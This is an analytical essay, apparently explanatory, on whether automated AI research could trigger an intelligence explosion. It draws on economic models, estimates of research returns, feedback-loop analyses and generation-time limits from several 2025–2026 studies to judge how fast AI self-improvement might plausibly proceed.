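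In GPT-5's six-month protein project, the mixtures needed only about five days of incubation. Even if everything else had taken no time, the project would have gone about 36 times faster.

The usual reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. Suppose a project takes 90 weeks of thinking and ten week-long trials, run one after another. Instant thinking would cut the total from 100 weeks to ten. A laboratory with unlimited thinking would also plan its trials far more thoroughly, and if it then needed only two, the project would take two weeks, fifty times faster than before. But fast thinkers may soon use up the ideas they can test in small trials, and having to run large ones would slow their progress.

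### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists have a formula for research that lets one input partly replace another:

Y = [aL<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)K<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the output of research, L is cognitive labour, and K is the number of experiments, on computers or in the world. The parameter a is the weight given to labour, and ρ describes how easily labour and experiments can replace each other. When ρ = −1 and K = 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a in place of p and L in place of s.

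L could grow enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one day. An AI as good as a top researcher, with the running costs of today's models, could therefore do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The table shows what extra labour achieves if the number of experiments stays the same, with a = 0.5 and a starting output of 1:

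| ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

With ρ = −1, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double output, while with ρ at zero or above, output has no cap. The two middle rows differ by less than a factor of two at first and by a factor of nine later on, so evidence from a modest increase in labour may not show which is right.

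Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number, ρ, for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They report it as σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when ρ is above zero. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labor can probably replace each other easily. On this measure, σ was 2.58, so ρ was about 0.6 and compute shortages would not cap progress.

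Whitfill and Wu then redefined an experiment as a trial nearly as large as the company's leading model, on the assumption that researchers learn mainly from trials of that size. Leading models grew so quickly that the price of one such trial rose faster than wages, even as the price of computing fell. With this definition, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

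The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, the ratio in a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large trials constant, which makes it very hard to learn what happens when the number changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute that year and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an experiment.

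The disagreement is about whether trials have to grow along with the models. If researchers can predict a result from trials a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small trials as the models grew. Chan and colleagues consider that plausible, since some predictions from very small trials already work, but they call the evidence on compute mixed.

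### Diminishing returns

Even with plenty of experiments, progress slows down if new ideas get harder to find. Researchers measure this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

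Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Two of the three uncertainty ranges include values below 1. At the average of the central estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

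This projection assumes complete automation and no shortage of compute or data. If the pattern continued, the tenth doubling would take about 12 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months. Training a leading model takes about three months, so the developers would eventually have to improve their systems without training new ones from scratch, or the pattern would break.

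### Three feedback loops

Software is the fastest of several loops through which AI could improve itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, also consider AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chip factories. They give rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself after full automation, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

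| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> times on Earth |

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots makes growth speed up. Software progress isn't guaranteed to speed up in the same way, because a software idea can be discovered only once.

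The last column measures "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from the human brain's efficiency. A lifetime of human learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would need 10<sup>29</sup>, so matching the brain would cut the operations needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>. An AI could also learn from better material than people do and use better algorithms than evolution found, which might multiply efficiency by another 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. The middle of the combined range is 10<sup>12</sup>. Forethought calls the note rough, and the assumption that an operation in a neural network is as useful as one in a brain could be badly wrong.

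A factor of 10<sup>12</sup> is 40 doublings, which would take 15 years at a steady 4.5 months each. In the accelerating projection based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, they would take 19 months. The gain in ability may be smaller than a factor of 10<sup>12</sup> sounds. Past steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousand times more effective compute, so 10<sup>12</sup> would be enough for four such steps.

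### Generation time

A feedback loop's speed depends on its delays as well as its strength. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction took two minutes to double only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

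Ord studies the same question for AI. He calls the time one full turn of the self-improvement loop takes its generation time, and asks when the loop could produce infinite growth by a particular date, as some economic models predict. If every turn takes at least three months, the loop can complete only a finite number of turns by any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Infinite growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a limited period. For example, if turns took 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into six months, and growth would be infinite even if every turn added the same amount.

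Growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than exponential. Let A be a system's ability, and suppose that each three-month turn adds A<sup>2</sup> to it:

| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles each turn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Each turn adds A<sup>2</sup> | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |

If the same growth happened continuously instead of in steps, A would become infinite after three months. With steps, A has only reached 2 by then.

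Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so his result is less of an obstacle to FOOM than it first appears. A three-million-fold improvement in 15 months might well be enough for FOOM. That number is hard to interpret, because intelligence has no agreed scale and the same progress looks much smaller on a logarithmic one. The fixed real-world step does rule out many generations in a few days.

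Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software that manages its tools and notes. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks generation time could plausibly fall to a minimum, after which ability would grow exponentially at machine speed and eventually level off.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the delay into a continuous equation. His central quantity, R, compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress has become. An improvement's effect grows over successive development cycles if R is above 1, and fades if R is below 1. For a delay of τ between an improvement and its return as better research, the growth rate cannot exceed

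ln(R)/τ

The effect can grow at most R-fold per delay. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, it can double at most every six months, no matter how much computing or labour the developer adds. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, where repeated doubling corresponds roughly to the repeated squaring in Ord's example. The two results are therefore compatible. A fixed delay limits how quickly growth builds up, but ability can still grow faster than exponentially.

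Burtsev also simulates the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which he represents by two arbitrary points on his scale. In the simulations with feedback, he keeps the delay at six months and changes only the strength of the feedback. The transition takes 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years with fairly weak feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest. He chose these strengths to illustrate the range, since nobody has measured them. The shortest transition takes slightly less than six months because improvements from the previous months are still taking effect, so a six-month delay doesn't guarantee six months of warning.

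### Software only

If all the work happens on computers, the slow steps are training runs and large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with no extra chips or staff, progress would keep accelerating only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it seems to be rising.

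The threshold is

1/(return to research × 6.5)

The index gains 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. Other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale to tenfold. The threshold would be about 18% with 2.5-fold growth and about 7% with tenfold growth, in which case today's 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs as a whole are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

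Tadepalli (2026) makes the reply to Amdahl's law more exact in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, an AI that can do 90% of them can speed it up at most tenfold. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. Tadepalli assumes instead that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, which raises the limit at 90% to about 370-fold. Under either assumption, the limit can keep rising even if AI never takes over every task. But each newly automated task also needs some of the same chips, so the software has to become more efficient as well.

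In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if returns are above 1 both for expanding the range of tasks AI can do and for improving efficiency. He estimates returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for the first and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for the second. When he varied all the uncertain inputs together, 49% of the simulations led to an explosion. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if either is a serious bottleneck.

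Acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two parts use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. They call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt".

FOOM still looks most plausible in software, but the estimated time is many months rather than days or weeks. It could go faster if developers can keep improving one model through further training, which takes much less time than training a new one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far this approach can go. Progress can also be rapid without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

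### Software and laboratory science

Self-improvement takes longer if the loop also needs physical experiments. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario is much like the one Kelly attacked, but the AI orders its proteins only after it has made all the improvements that don't require new chip factories. The laboratories deliver in 72 hours. Twenty such orders in a row would take 60 days, which could still count as FOOM, whereas 20 successive chip designs would take five to nine years, which is too slow to count.

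Ord describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes half a year. If this pattern continues, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

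Each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next only if every step speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and a tenth of that, about ten weeks, goes on making and testing the chips and never shrinks. After four years, computers have doubled in speed three times, to eight times their original speed. Every later doubling takes at least ten weeks. Twenty doublings, roughly the millionfold gain that Forethought thinks is left in chip technology, take about 7.6 years. If the fixed part is six months, they take 13 years.

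Both figures imply progress that is extremely fast by historical standards but falls short of FOOM. If each round of self-improvement involves a few months of unavoidable waiting, growth is rapid but steady rather than explosive. Amodei's guess that biology would go at least ten times faster is about what Amdahl's law gives if a tenth of the work can't speed up. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

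These laboratory results are less sensitive to their assumptions than those of the software models. Doubling the number of rounds of experiments only doubles the waiting time, while lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 in the software models turns an acceleration into a slowdown. But estimates of the number of rounds differ by far more than a factor of two. An AI might also invent a faster experiment, which would shorten every later round.

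### Skills learned through use in the economy

Some skills may require practice in real jobs, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in a 2025 essay that progress could still be very fast. In his "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", copies of one AI do different jobs across the economy, learn from experience as people do, and combine what they learn. The AI could become superhuman this way even without designing better successors. Patel thought it would first have to become much better than 2025 models at continuing to learn on the job.

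Copies of an AI can learn some skills much faster by combining their experience. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, which 10,000 copies can collect in two hours. They would quickly learn how to answer a customer or repair a common fault. But if a manager has to wait a year to see whether a strategy works, the copies do too. After that year, they have 10,000 results about a strategy's first year but still don't know how any strategy does in later years. If learning to run a company takes five such lessons, one after another, it takes five years regardless of the number of copies.

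In Patel's scenario, AI gets the practice that Reed thinks it would lack in an isolated laboratory, but only if companies give it the jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could speed up while progress in the broad ones doesn't, for example if there is no good data for training them.

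They also describe economic loops, in which useful AI earns money that buys chips and data, which make the AI more useful. In their model, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. By their rough figures, the software loop is now at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.4. Nobody has a good estimate of their strength. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But investors have funded most of the AI companies' spending so far, so the companies can buy chips before they earn the revenue to pay for them.

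Improvements that spread between organisations could also raise R enough to sustain acceleration. Suppose two companies in Burtsev's model each have an R of 0.7 when working alone, which is too low to sustain acceleration. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, R for the pair is 1.1, and their progress accelerates.

Building factories, persuading customers and training AI on slow outcomes would probably spread this kind of explosion over years. The estimate depends heavily on how widely companies already use AI when it becomes able to learn on the job. If AI is already doing most kinds of work by then, it could take only days to master the skills that give quick feedback. Skills such as running a company or treating a chronic illness would still take as long to learn as their results take to appear.
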